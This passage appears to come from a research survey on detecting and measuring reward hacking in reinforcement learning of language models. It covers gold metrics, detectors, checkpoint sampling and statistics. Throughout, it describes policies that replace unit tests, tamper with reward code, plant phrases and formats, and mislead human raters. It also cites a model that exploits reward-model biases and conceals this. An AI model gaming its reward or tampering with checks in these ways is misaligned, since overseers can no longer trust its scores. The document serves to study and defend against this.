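where b is 1 if the response contains the feature and 0 otherwise. The clean score serves as the gold metric. The average gap is half the share of responses with the feature, so the tester knows exactly how much of the reward comes from the exploit.

This makes it possible to date onset, though the date depends on the thresholds. The researchers looked for the first step at which the gap reached 0.08, 0.10 or 0.12 and the feature appeared in at least 15%, 20%, 25% or 30% of the top-scoring responses. They smoothed both measures over five steps, tried all 12 combinations of thresholds, and used the most common result as the onset. For a planted phrase in medical answers, every combination gave an onset between steps 91 and 95. For a planted format in the instruction-following task, the onsets ranged from step 301 to step 443 because the format spread gradually.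 The rules don't require the clean score to fall, so they date the spread of the exploit rather than the loss of quality.

To check the clean judge, two of the researchers scored responses from 24 randomly chosen training steps using the same rubrics. Their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095 on a 0-to-1 scale. This shows that the judge applied the rubrics much as the researchers did, but not that the rubrics covered everything users care about. Both judges ran on the same model, Qwen3.5-27B. CHERRL can therefore show when a planted exploit spreads, but if the policy finds another feature the clean judge overrates, both scores will rise.

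In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a stronger judge for models that answer questions about images. In their main task, the policy had to answer harmless requests and refuse risky ones. The simplest reward depended largely on whether the policy refused, and on ambiguous requests it was higher for refusing than for answering. The gold metric was a 235-billion-parameter model, which they call an oracle, that was also given the image, a risk label and a reference answer. As training raised the reward of a 2-billion-parameter policy, the oracle's average score fell by 0.98 points on a ten-point scale, and the oracle classed 42.6% of the responses as reward hacking.

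In a second task, the policy answered questions about charts, and the reward depended only on the format of the answer. The reward grew 4.7-fold and accuracy only 1.1-fold, so most of the gain in reward had little to do with reading charts. The ratio between these figures has no fixed meaning, though, because adding a constant to every reward would change it.

An average score can also rise while many responses get worse. When the reward included overlap with a reference answer, the oracle's average score for the 2-billion-parameter policy rose by 0.21 points, yet 40% of its responses scored lower than the starting policy's. Some of those losses may be due to chance, because two responses from an unchanged policy would also receive different scores. Comparing two sets of responses from the starting policy would show how many losses to expect without training.

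The oracle had no large-scale check against human ratings. In some of the chart experiments, it also supplied part of the training reward by judging whether an answer was grounded in the image. Adding this reward lowered the hacking rate from 10.0% to 8.5%. In the safety task, where a keyword check rewarded visual evidence instead, the rate rose from 25.5% to 27.7%. Yao and colleagues conclude that visual evidence helps only if the verifier is reliable. That is plausible, but the tasks also differed, and some of the improvement on charts may have come from learning what the oracle accepts. A judge from another model family would have given stronger evidence.

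### Human raters

Human raters can notice problems that nobody wrote a test for, but they are expensive and often disagree. In AlpacaFarm, 1,000 human comparisons cost about $300, while simulated raters cost $12 for the same number. Having people compare one model's responses with the reference model's on 805 prompts cost $242, so scoring 20 checkpoints this way would have cost $4,840.

More ratings reduce noise but not the errors that raters share with the proxy. Wen and colleagues tested whether training could make wrong answers more convincing to people. Their raters had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a program. Before designing the programming reward, the researchers ran a pilot study and found that people typically wrote two or three simple tests, so they used the two easiest tests as the reward to imitate this habit.

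Human ratings correlated more strongly with the resulting proxy reward (0.59) than with actual correctness (0.49). After training, raters approved 14.3 percentage points more programs, although correctness barely improved. Among problems that both the original and the trained model got wrong, the share of programs that raters accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. In the reading task, with a reward model trained for that task, this share rose from 41.0% to 65.1%.

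These numbers may reflect faulty training more than anything about human raters. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and found major bugs that made the setup unrealistic and especially prone to reward exploitation. In the programming task, for example, the training code cut off about 35% of the prompts. A policy given only part of a problem has little chance of learning to solve it, but it can still learn to produce something that looks right. When Chandna and colleagues corrected the reading experiment that used a general reward model, they found no evidence for the original claim, and training appeared to improve correctness instead. They did not rerun the other two experiments.

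Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people. The algebra of shared error also holds whatever happened in these runs. The size of the effect in a properly working training run remains uncertain.

A tester who uses human raters should give them more time and information than the people whose preferences trained the reward. In the reading task, for example, groups of three to five people with no time limit determined the correct answers, so careful human judgment served as the gold metric for hurried judgment. Experts with access to sources, reference solutions or test results could similarly check a small sample.

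### Detectors for a known exploit

A detector counts a particular behaviour instead of scoring quality. It can be a simple rule that searches for a replaced test function, or a language model that reads the transcript. It can reveal an exploit while the average gold score is still rising, but a low count doesn't rule out exploits the detector can't recognize.

*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko et al., 2026) combined 11 public datasets of reward hacking and tested six language models as detectors on 5,021 transcripts. It scored them by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen exploit a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest response. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.817 and 0.962. At the same decision threshold, the best flagged 2.2% of honest responses and the worst flagged 35.3%.

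Performance also varied with the type of transcript. The four strongest models with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on two datasets of long tasks with tool use than on the rest, and the share of exploits they caught was about 25 to 28 points lower. Those two datasets also differed from the rest in length, labelling and types of exploit, so tool use may not be the cause. Either way, a tester needs to recheck a detector that works on short coding answers before applying it to long tasks.

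A tester can correct for known error rates. If the detector flags a share t of exploits and a share f of honest responses, then

true exploit rate = (flagged share − f)/(t − f).

If the detector flags 90% of exploits (t) and 2.2% of clean rollouts (f), it will flag 2.2% of rollouts in a run with no exploits, and a flagged share of 10% implies a true rate of 8.9%. If it catches only 65% of exploits on longer tasks, the same flagged share implies a true rate of 12.4%. The correction fails if t changes during training. For example, when a policy moves from an obvious exploit to a subtler one, the flagged share can fall while the true rate rises.

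Comparing checkpoints helps reveal subtle exploits, such as a polite closing phrase that wouldn't be suspicious in one response but appears in most responses after step 90. In the CHERRL experiments, a language model that examined three responses at each of 16 steps, without comparing steps, missed the exploitation in three of the six exploited runs. Giving it the proxy score didn't help. An agent that could choose checkpoints, compare them and calculate statistics recognized exploitation in all six. Its estimate of the onset was within 16 steps of the reference in five runs and 82 steps late in the sixth, where the format spread gradually.

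Training a detector on known exploits doesn't guarantee it will detect others. Quan and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on five of their six datasets at a time and tested it on the remaining one. Its AUROC rose on five of the six held-out datasets but fell by 0.14 on the other. A detector should therefore supplement a measure of quality rather than replace it.

### What counts as an exploit

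The definition of an exploit can change the result as much as the choice of detector. In the LeetCode environment described earlier, the final exploit rate is about 79% if answers that replace the tests but also solve the problem correctly are excluded, and 93% if they are included. A gold metric that measures only correctness counts these answers, 14% of the total, as successes, whereas Deng and colleagues count them as exploits.

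*RH-Detect* is ambiguous about whether a correct solution can count as reward exploitation. Its general definition covers responses that satisfy an evaluation without completing the intended task, which would exclude correct solutions. But its reward tampering category covers any direct change to the code that computes the reward, which would apply even when the solution is correct. Yao and colleagues count a correct answer as exploitation in their main example, where the policy gives the right answer about a chart but invents the visual evidence for it.

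The oracle's instructions in that study also count needless refusals as hacking, whether or not training caused them. To look for an effect of training, the researchers calculated a separate rate using only responses that earned more proxy reward than the starting policy's responses. In several settings this rate was higher than the overall one, so the gains in reward were concentrated in responses that the oracle rejected. The starting policy may already refuse too often, so it still has to be measured separately.

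The right definition depends on the question. Someone who wants to know whether the programs work should count correct solutions as successes. Someone studying what the reward reinforces should count every case of tampering, because full marks reinforce the tampering along with the solution, and the policy can later tamper on problems it can't solve. A test report can serve both by giving the shares of correct and incorrect answers, each with and without tampering.

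### A procedure for choosing and validating the metric

The tester should first list what the proxy leaves out and what it might reward by mistake. The gold metric should use a different source of information from the proxy. For code, this could be hidden tests in a separate environment, plus a tampering detector. For open-ended answers, it could be a judge from a different model family with access to reference answers, plus expert ratings of a small sample. The tester should finalize the judge's instructions and the definition of an exploit before seeing the results.

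Before training, the tester can check for errors shared by the proxy and the gold metric. The test is to add a feature that the proxy may reward, such as self-praise or padding, to responses from the starting policy without changing their substance. If both scores rise, the two metrics share that error. The tester should also submit worthless answers, including the kinds that fooled the judges in the experiments by Lyu and colleagues.

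The next check is a positive control, a model already known to exploit its reward. The easiest way to make one is to fine-tune a copy of the policy on examples of the exploit, or to continue training it on a deliberately flawed reward until the exploit is common. Testers can also use public models and data. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) provides a model that exploits the biases of reward models and conceals this. For coding tasks, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom) provides code and some checkpoints and rollouts from its experiments.

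The gold metric has to detect partial exploitation as well as a fully exploited model. To measure its sensitivity, the tester can mix known shares of the control's responses with responses from an honest policy. Suppose the honest policy scores 60 and the control scores 10. Replacing 5% of the honest responses should lower the average by 2.5 points, and replacing 20% should lower it by 10. If the tester can only detect changes of 5 points or more, the exploit will go unnoticed until it reaches about 10% of responses. If the score doesn't fall at all, the metric can't detect the exploit and the tester needs another one.

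The procedure also needs a negative control, a policy that improved without exploiting the reward. In CHERRL, this is the policy trained on the clean judge alone. A metric that lowers the score of every trained policy may be responding to harmless changes in style, and would raise false alarms about a sound reward.

During the real run, experts should score samples from both early and late checkpoints without knowing which is which. In the confident-tone example, the gold metric was correct at the start, so an early check would have found nothing wrong. By the end, it gave 58 points to answers that experts would have scored at 50. The gap grew during training because the policy learned to produce answers that the metric overrates.

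The tester should also avoid using the gold metric to make training decisions. Choosing the best of 50 checkpoints by gold score is a mild form of best-of-n selection, and it favours checkpoints that the metric overrates. If developers use the metric to choose settings or decide when to stop, they need another measure for the final result.

Passing a positive control shows only that the metric can detect that particular exploit. Wen and colleagues tried to detect incorrect programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. A similar probe in earlier work had identified flawed programs from a deliberately corrupted model with an AUROC of 0.993, but theirs did little better than chance on the model they had trained. The bugs in their training also make this comparison less certain, but planted behaviour may well be easier to detect than behaviour a policy develops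 by itself. At least one positive control should therefore come from ordinary training on a flawed reward, without examples of the exploit.

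## How many checkpoints, samples and repeated runs are needed

A tester who applies a sound gold metric only at the end of a run can still miss exploitation. The clearest evidence comes from Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), who scored policies during and after training in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*.

### What final checkpoints hide

They studied Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. DPO trains a policy directly on pairs of responses in which one is preferred to the other. It needs no separate reward model and no new rollouts. For each pair it computes

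margin = β × [log(p₁/q₁) − log(p₂/q₂)],

where p₁ and p₂ are the current policy's probabilities for the preferred and the rejected response, and q₁ and q₂ are the starting policy's. Training raises this margin. The term β log(p/q) acts as an implicit reward, so the policy serves as its own reward model. The coefficient β works like a KL penalty, because with a small β the policy has to move further from its start to reach the same margin. IPO aims for a margin of exactly 1 and SLiC stops pushing once the margin reaches 1, while DPO keeps pushing with decreasing force.

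The policies were Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, trained to summarize Reddit posts. Three methods, seven values of β and three model sizes make 63 combinations. Each run made one pass over about 92,000 pairs, or roughly 720 steps of 128 pairs. GPT-4 compared the policies' summaries with those in the dataset to produce a win rate for the final policy and four intermediate checkpoints.

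Across settings, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. With weak penalties, most runs peaked after a quarter of the data. A tester who scored only the final checkpoints would have concluded that weak penalties produce poor policies, even though many of those runs had a better policy about 540 steps earlier.

Under DPO and SLiC, a policy's win rate had little relation to its training loss or its accuracy at telling preferred responses from rejected ones. IPO showed a weak relationship, but only because larger models did better on both the training statistics and win rate. Testers therefore can't use these easily collected statistics to find where win rate peaks.

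Rafailov and colleagues suggest that too many different policies fit the preference pairs equally well. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contain one pair that favours the first over the second and one with the opposite preference. A policy that splits its probability evenly between those two responses minimizes the DPO loss, and so does a policy that always gives the third, which does not appear in the data. In a small simulated task, all three methods moved probability onto responses outside the data.

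Model size also mattered. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from its starting point and overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Since a DPO policy is its own reward model, this may be another case of larger reward models withstanding more optimization.

The researchers also fitted the reinforcement learning law from the scaling studies, d(a − b log d), with win rates in place of gold scores. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL divergence. However, a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about as well. At twice the peak distance, the reinforcement learning law predicts a loss of 39% of the gain, while the best-of-n law predicts a loss of all of it. The fit therefore supports a rise and fall, but testers can't use it to predict how steep the fall will be.

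Later experiments found the same early peak. In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for two passes with three seeds, using a reward model as the gold metric. Under a weak penalty, most methods peaked after 30 to 40% of the data. Their own variant, which gives less weight to pairs the current policy has become unlikely to produce, showed no decline over the two passes. In their survey, Wang and colleagues interpret the early decline as a sign that overoptimization occurs in preference training in general, not only in methods with a separate reward model.

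### How far apart checkpoints can be

When the first intermediate checkpoint scores best, the true peak could lie anywhere between the start of training and the second intermediate checkpoint. In the Pythia runs, that range covers half the data, or about 360 steps.

For a gradual decline, widely spaced checkpoints are usually enough because the reinforcement learning law is very flat near its peak. In a run without a KL penalty, if each checkpoint comes at 1.5 times the step of the previous one, the law predicts that at least one will be within 5% of the maximum gold score. Nine checkpoints, at about steps 100, 150, 225, 340, 500, 760, 1,140, 1,700 and 2,560, are enough to capture a peak anywhere between steps 150 and 1,300 and the decline after it.

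Checkpoints need to be closer together to catch sudden exploits. If an exploit doubles every ten steps, it grows from 1% of rollouts to half of them in about 56 steps. With checkpoints 25 steps apart, at least two will fall within that rise. With checkpoints 100 steps apart, there may be none, and the tester would know only that onset came somewhere in those 100 steps, which statisticians call interval censoring.

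Saving a checkpoint is much cheaper than scoring one, so the tester can save many and score few. Suppose a run lasts 1,000 steps and the tester saves a copy every ten. The procedure is:

1. Score the checkpoints at steps 0, 250, 500, 750 and 1,000.
2. Find the interval in which the score changes, for example from no exploits at step 500 to 80% at step 750.
3. Score a checkpoint near the middle of that interval, keep the half that contains the change, and repeat.

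An interval of 250 steps contains 25 gaps of ten steps, so five more evaluations, each roughly halving the interval, locate the onset to within ten steps. The total is then 10 evaluations instead of 101. A 4-billion-parameter model takes up about 8 GB at 16 bits per parameter, so 100 copies need about 800 GB. If training changes only small matrices added to the model, as in the runs by Deng and colleagues, the tester can save only those matrices.

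To find a peak, the tester scores checkpoints on both sides of the best one and stops when neighbouring scores differ by no more than the noise.

Bisection can miss changes that reverse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes an analysis in which true quality can follow several paths, including falling and then improving. Wu and Tang's models, for example, replaced the tests at first, then largely stopped before the exploit came to dominate. Similar scores at two checkpoints don't rule out a change between them, so the tester should also score a few checkpoints from intervals that look flat.

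If the exploit is already known, researchers can run a detector on the training rollouts, which exist for every step. Deng and colleagues labelled all of their rollouts this way. This method shows when the exploit began without extra sampling, though the exploit rate measured at each step is noisy because it depends on which prompts were in the batch.

### How many samples each checkpoint needs

Suppose a policy's win rate against a fixed opponent falls from 55% to 52% between two checkpoints. Each comparison is a win or a loss, so its variance is p(1 − p), where p is the win rate. This is about 0.25 when p is near one half. With n comparisons at each checkpoint, the variance of the difference between the two win rates is about 0.5/n.

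The usual target is an 80% chance of detecting a real change, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The true difference then has to be 2.8 standard errors, the sum of 1.96 for the false-alarm limit and 0.84 for the 80% chance of detection. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, adapts this standard calculation to language models. Here it gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5/0.03² = 7.84 × 0.5/0.0009 ≈ 4,400.

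The sample size depends on the square of the difference:

| Fall in win rate | Comparisons per checkpoint |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 400 |
| 5 points | 1,600 |
| 3 points | 4,400 |
| 1 point | 39,000 |

At the prices reported for AlpacaFarm, 4,400 comparisons would cost about $1,300 with human raters and $53 with simulated ones.

Rafailov and colleagues used 256 prompts per evaluation. By this calculation, the test could reliably detect a difference between two of their checkpoints only if it was at least about 12 points. The decline in any one of their curves may therefore be noise. The overall finding is more secure because the same pattern appeared across methods, sizes and penalties.

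Testers can reduce the noise by giving every checkpoint the same prompts and analysing the difference in scores on each prompt. Some prompts are hard for every checkpoint, and this shared difficulty cancels out. If two checkpoints' scores have a correlation of 0.5, the number of comparisons needed to detect a three-point fall halves to about 2,200.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows how much the method of analysis can matter when comparing training curves. Two runs started from the same checkpoint and were tested on 500 software problems. Treating the two sets of results as unrelated showed no meaningful difference. Matching them by problem gave a difference of 1.7 standard errors, and also averaging each problem's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5. This averaging suits gradual changes, but it would spread a sudden onset across all five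 checkpoints.

Sampling several answers to each prompt also helps, but less than adding prompts. In Miller's 198-question example, sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Sampling one answer to each of ten times as many questions would lower it to about 4.2. Reducing the sampling temperature, which makes answers less random, is a poor substitute because it changes the behaviour under test.

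A smooth training curve can make a result look more certain than it is. Wang points out that every checkpoint is scored on the same questions, so the curve's fluctuations reflect only the randomness of the answers. They don't show how much the curve would change with different questions. If the gold score falls on one set of 100 prompts, a tester who wants to generalize to other prompts has to account for the uncertainty from using only those 100.

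Related test items cause a similar error. Answers to the same prompt are not independent, so sixteen answers to each of 100 prompts should not be counted as 1,600 independent measurements. The same applies to paraphrases of one question. When Miller took such grouping into account on real benchmarks, the standard error grew by up to a factor of three. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If the true standard error is twice the reported one, the tester needs four times as many samples to reach the reported precision. Testers can correct the error by resampling whole prompts, with all their answers, when they calculate uncertainty.

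Detecting a sudden exploit takes far fewer samples. If the exploit rate jumps from 1% to 50%, a few dozen responses per checkpoint are enough to detect it. In place of one precise measurement with 4,400 comparisons, a tester could check 110 checkpoints with 40 responses each. A test for both patterns can use small samples at many checkpoints and large samples at a few.

### The bias from picking the best checkpoint

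Many papers score every checkpoint with the gold metric and report the highest score. That score is too high, even if the metric measures the right thing, because the checkpoint was selected partly for random measurement error in its favor.

Suppose the true win rate stays at 50% throughout a run. A tester scores 20 checkpoints, each on its own set of 256 prompts, so each score has a standard error of 3.1 points. The highest of the 20 scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true rate, so the tester reports a best win rate of about 56%.

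The same bias can create false evidence of overoptimization. The final checkpoint will typically score around 50%, so performance appears to fall six points from its peak. If the proxy reward rose during the run, the result matches the pattern expected from overoptimization. Using the same prompts throughout shrinks the bias but doesn't remove it.

To keep luck from inflating the best checkpoint's score, the tester can choose that checkpoint using half of the prompts, then score it and the final checkpoint on the other half. The second score is unbiased because those prompts played no part in the choice. This also makes comparisons between methods fairer, since a method with 50 saved checkpoints has more chances of a lucky score than one with five.

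Testing 20 checkpoints separately for a decline, each at the 5% level, gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such comparisons, reanalysed a public ranking of models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbours were no longer significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The simplest correction divides the 5% by 20, which raises the sample needed to detect a three-point fall from 4,400 to about 8,300. The tester can avoid this correction by naming one comparison in advance, such as the checkpoint at step 500 against the last one.

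### How many runs of the same recipe

More prompts reduce uncertainty about one trained policy, but they don't show what another seed would have produced. Wang compared models trained identically except for the seed. On one benchmark, these models differed significantly more often than sampling noise alone would explain.

Sudden onsets make the problem worse, because one run may exploit its reward while another of the same recipe doesn't. Suppose a share s of all runs would reach onset within the planned length. If none of n runs does so, solving (1 − s)ⁿ = 0.05, as in the rule of three, gives the 95% upper limit on s:

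s = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Runs, none with an onset | Upper limit on the share of runs that exploit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

Many papers report fewer than five runs. Even if five runs show no exploitation, the recipe could still lead to exploitation almost half the time. This upper limit applies only to that recipe and run length, and only to exploits that the gold metric or detector can find.

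Repeated runs take a lot of compute. Deng and colleagues put the average run of their 4-billion-parameter model at about 49 GPU-hours, so 59 runs would take roughly 2,900 GPU-hours. Runs of a smaller model would take less compute but can't directly replace them, because the limit holds only for the recipe tested.

Even when every run reaches onset, a handful of runs gives only a rough estimate of when onset occurs. In the same study, the median onset of five runs differed from that of five others by 9% to 45%, depending on the recipe, except for one recipe where there was no difference. If one method's median onset comes 20% later than another's with five runs each, the difference may well be due to chance.

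### Why an average over seeds can mislead

Papers often plot the average of several runs with a shaded band around it. When an exploit appears suddenly, the averaged curve can show a pattern that did not occur in any of the runs.

In a hypothetical set of ten 200-step runs, the exploit rate jumps from 0 to 100% in four runs, at steps 90, 110, 150 and 180, and stays at 0 in the other six. The average rate is 0 until step 90, then rises to 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Each of the four runs changed in a single step, but the average looks like a gradual increase that a developer could notice and stop in time. With more runs, the average would rise more smoothly.

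The average also misses onset, because the averaged curve never reaches the 50% threshold even though four of the ten runs did. The tester should plot each run and calculate its onset separately before combining the runs. To show what a typical onset looks like, the tester can shift the curves so that all onsets line up at zero.

### Runs that end before onset

The six runs without an onset are censored, and recording their onsets as 200 treats a lower limit as a measurement:

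average onset = (90 + 110 + 150 + 180 + 6 × 200)/10 = 173.

If the tester had trained all ten runs for 400 steps and the six had still shown no exploitation, the same method would give an average of 293 steps. The extra 120 steps come entirely from the longer test, since the recipe and its behaviour are the same. Leaving out the six runs is no better, because the resulting average of 132.5 steps ignores most of the evidence that exploitation is slow or absent.

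Deng and colleagues record such runs at the last step, which doesn't affect the median as long as more than half of the runs reach onset. In the example only four of ten do, so this method would give a median of 200, although the tester knows only that the median is above 200.

The Kaplan–Meier estimate handles censored runs correctly. Medical researchers use it for patients who are still alive when a study ends, and *Too much information* (2022) applies it to a closer parallel, programs that the researchers stopped at a time limit. It estimates S(t), the share of runs that are still free of the exploit after step t. At each onset, the estimate is multiplied by

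1 − (onsets at that step)/(runs still under observation just before it).

For the ten runs, this gives:

| Step | Runs under observation | Onsets | Share still free of the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 = 90% |
| 110 | 9 | 1 | 90% × 8/9 = 80% |
| 150 | 8 | 1 | 80% × 7/8 = 70% |
| 180 | 7 | 1 | 70% × 6/7 = 60% |

The curve stays at 60% until step 200 and then stops, because no run went further. If the tester had recorded step 200 as the onset for the six runs, the curve would drop to zero there, as if every run had exploited its reward.

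When all runs have the same length, the estimate equals a simple count, six out of ten. It becomes useful when some stop early. Suppose two of the six clean runs crashed, one at step 100 and the other at step 160. The number under observation is then 10 at step 90, 8 at step 110, 7 at step 150 and 5 at step 180:

9/10 × 7/8 × 6/7 × 4/5 = 54%.

Counting the crashed runs as clean would put the share of clean runs at 60%, and leaving them out would put it at 50%. The Kaplan–Meier estimate uses each run for as long as it lasted.

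Runs that stop before the exploit appears can be included in the estimate only if they stop for reasons unrelated to the exploit. If developers end runs because the outputs start to look odd, they remove the runs closest to onset, and the estimated share of runs that exploit will be too low. Those runs should continue until they reach the threshold or the planned length. A small number of runs also makes the estimate uncertain. If the exploit appears within 200 steps in four of ten runs of equal length, the 95% confidence interval for the share of runs that exploit by then is 12% to 74%.

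### Summaries of the whole run

Some researchers reduce an entire run to one number, such as the area between the proxy and gold curves. This avoids relying on one checkpoint, but it mixes the size of the gap with how long it lasted.

A harmless offset and an exploit that has just taken over can produce the same area under the gap curve. In one 200-step run, the gap could be a constant 0.1, perhaps only because the two scores use slightly different scales. In another, it could be zero until step 175 and then jump to 0.8. Both areas equal 20 at step 200. If training continued for another 100 steps at the same gaps, the first area would grow to 30 and the second to 100.

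Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, base their main result on such an area. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model with DPO at three values of β, then continued with online training, in which the policy generated new answers to mathematics problems and three small reward models scored them. The gold metric was the share of correct final answers. One might expect a stronger penalty in the first stage to make the second safer, but the area rose with β:

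| β in DPO training | Area under the positive part of the gap |
|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 |

Sahoo and colleagues conclude that cautious preference training makes later exploitation worse, but their evidence is weak. They report a perfect rank correlation across three points as statistically significant, although it could easily be chance, since three unrelated numbers come out in increasing order one time in six. They also fit a curve with three adjustable coefficients to the three points, which they acknowledge guarantees a near-perfect fit. They give no standard errors for the areas, so it is unclear how much the areas would vary between seeds.

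The paper's formula for the gap causes further problems. It divides each score by its starting value, then subtracts the gold score from the proxy. With the smallest β, the gap reached about −3 million, probably because the first batch contained no correct answers. The formula adds a tiny constant, about 0.0000001, to avoid division by zero, so a later accuracy of 36% would become roughly 3 million. Most of the measured gaps were negative, which by the paper's definition means that accuracy had grown more than the proxy relative to their starting values. The paper instead interprets a negative gap as the proxy overestimating performance.

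The area adds up only the positive gaps, so it is sensitive to noise. If the true gap is zero and the measured gap varies around it with a standard deviation of 0.5, the positive parts average 0.2 per step, and a 200-step run accumulates an area of 40 without any exploitation. A condition with noisier scores can therefore appear to exploit its reward more.

The area between the proxy and gold curves is useful only if the scores are on fixed scales, the starting gap is subtracted and negative values are kept. Runs should be equally long and evaluated at the same steps. Sahoo and colleagues recommend at least one evaluation every 50 steps and a standard error from three or more seeds. The tester should publish both curves along with the area, because an earlier onset, a larger gap or a longer run can each increase it.

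## Telling a mitigation that prevents exploitation from one that delays it

Researchers usually test a mitigation (a change to the reward or training meant to reduce exploitation) by training one policy with it and one without. If only the unmitigated policy exploits its reward, they tend to conclude that the mitigation works. But the mitigated policy can appear free of exploitation for several reasons.

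The mitigation may have prevented exploitation, so that further training with the same recipe would never produce it. It may have only delayed exploitation, so that the policy learns more of the real task first but would still exploit its reward in a longer run. It may have slowed all learning, so that the policy hasn't yet changed as much as the unprotected policy had when it began exploiting its reward. Or the policy may already be exploiting its reward in a way the gold metric doesn't detect.

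### Tests that separate the explanations

Each pair of explanations predicts a different result for at least one test:

| Explanations | Test | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Prevented or delayed | Train the mitigated policy for longer | Delayed exploitation eventually appears |
| Prevented or slowed | Compare the policies at equal distance d or equal proxy gain | A slowed policy hasn't reached the point at which the baseline began to exploit its reward |
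| Prevented or hidden | Rescore saved checkpoints with a metric that makes different errors | Hidden exploitation shows up in checkpoints that looked clean |
| Delayed or slowed | Plot exploitation against distance instead of steps | A slowed policy exploits at the same distance as the baseline, a delayed one at a greater distance |
| Delayed or hidden | Rescore the saved checkpoints, then train for longer | Delayed exploitation appears only in the new checkpoints |
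| Slowed or hidden | Check how far the policy has moved and how much proxy reward it has gained | A slowed policy has moved little and gained little |

Rescoring needs no new training, so it makes sense to do it first. Longer training needs the most compute of any test, and it can show that a mitigation failed to prevent exploitation but not that it succeeded. If no exploitation appears, the mitigation may still be delaying it past the end of the run.

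A tester can sometimes show, without training a model, that a mitigation doesn't prevent an exploit. The tester uses the mitigated reward to score examples of the exploit and honest responses to the same prompts. If the exploits still score higher, training will tend to reinforce them, and the mitigation probably only delays their spread. If they score lower, the reward no longer favors those exploits, though it might still favor others.

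### How a later peak can look like prevention

Under the reinforcement learning law from the scaling studies, R = d(a − b log d), the gold score peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). If a = 3 and b = 1, the baseline peaks at d = e², or about 7.4. If a mitigation cuts b by a fifth and leaves a unchanged, a/b rises to 3/0.8 = 3.75, and the peak moves to d = e^2.75, or about 15.6.

| Distance d | Baseline gold score | Mitigated gold score |
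|---|---|---|
| 3.7 | 6.3 | 7.2 |
| 7.4 | 7.4 (peak) | 10.3 |
| 11.1 | 6.6 | 11.9 |
| 15.6 | 3.9 | 12.5 (peak) |
| 23.5 | −3.7 | 11.1 |

The baseline falls 11% below its peak at d = 11.1, and the mitigated run would do the same at d = 23.5. Without a KL penalty, reaching d = 23.5 would take about twice as many steps as reaching d = 11.1. If both runs end at d = 11.1, the mitigated run is still improving, and a researcher could easily report that the mitigation had eliminated overoptimization rather than delayed it. The mitigation is still useful, because its best policy scores 69% higher than the baseline's best.

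Now suppose the mitigation leaves both coefficients unchanged but halves the distance covered per step. When the baseline reaches d = 11.1, the mitigated policy is at d = 5.5, with a gold score of 7.1 that is still rising. Plotted against steps, the two curves look much like those in the first case, but they coincide when plotted against distance because the mitigation has only slowed the run.

The length of run needed to reveal a delay depends heavily on how much the mitigation helps:

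| Cut in b | Distance at the peak | KL divergence at the peak (nats) | Steps until the score is 11% below its peak, if the baseline peaks at step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 55 | 1,500 |
| 10% | 10.3 | 106 | 2,100 |
| 20% | 15.6 | 245 | 3,200 |
| 30% | 26.7 | 714 | 5,400 |
| 50% | 148 | 22,000 | 30,000 |

The last row is far outside the range in which anyone has tested the law, so its numbers are only illustrative. A delay of that size would be as good as prevention for a developer who plans to train for 3,000 steps, but not if the developer later trained for much longer or changed the recipe.

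A delay can also look like prevention when exploits appear suddenly. Lyu and colleagues fitted a relation in which the onset step equals 281 divided by the number of rewarded exploits per step. A mitigation that lowers that number from four to two would move onset from about step 70 to about step 140, so a 100-step comparison would show exploitation only in the policy trained without the mitigation.

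### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble is a natural mitigation because several reward models are less likely to all overrate a bad response than a single model is. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on identical data with different seeds and compared three ways of combining their scores. Mean optimization takes the average, worst-case optimization takes the lowest score, and uncertainty-weighted optimization subtracts the variance times a coefficient λ from the average.

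Suppose the five models give one response scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, and give another response 2.5 each. The first response has the higher average, 3 to 2.5, because of a single high score. Ranking by the lowest score puts the second response ahead, 2.5 to 2. The uncertainty-weighted score with λ = 0.5 also puts the second ahead, because the first response's variance of 4 lowers its score to 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1, while the second has no variance and stays at 2.5. But if all five models wrongly gave the first response a 7, all three methods would rank it first.

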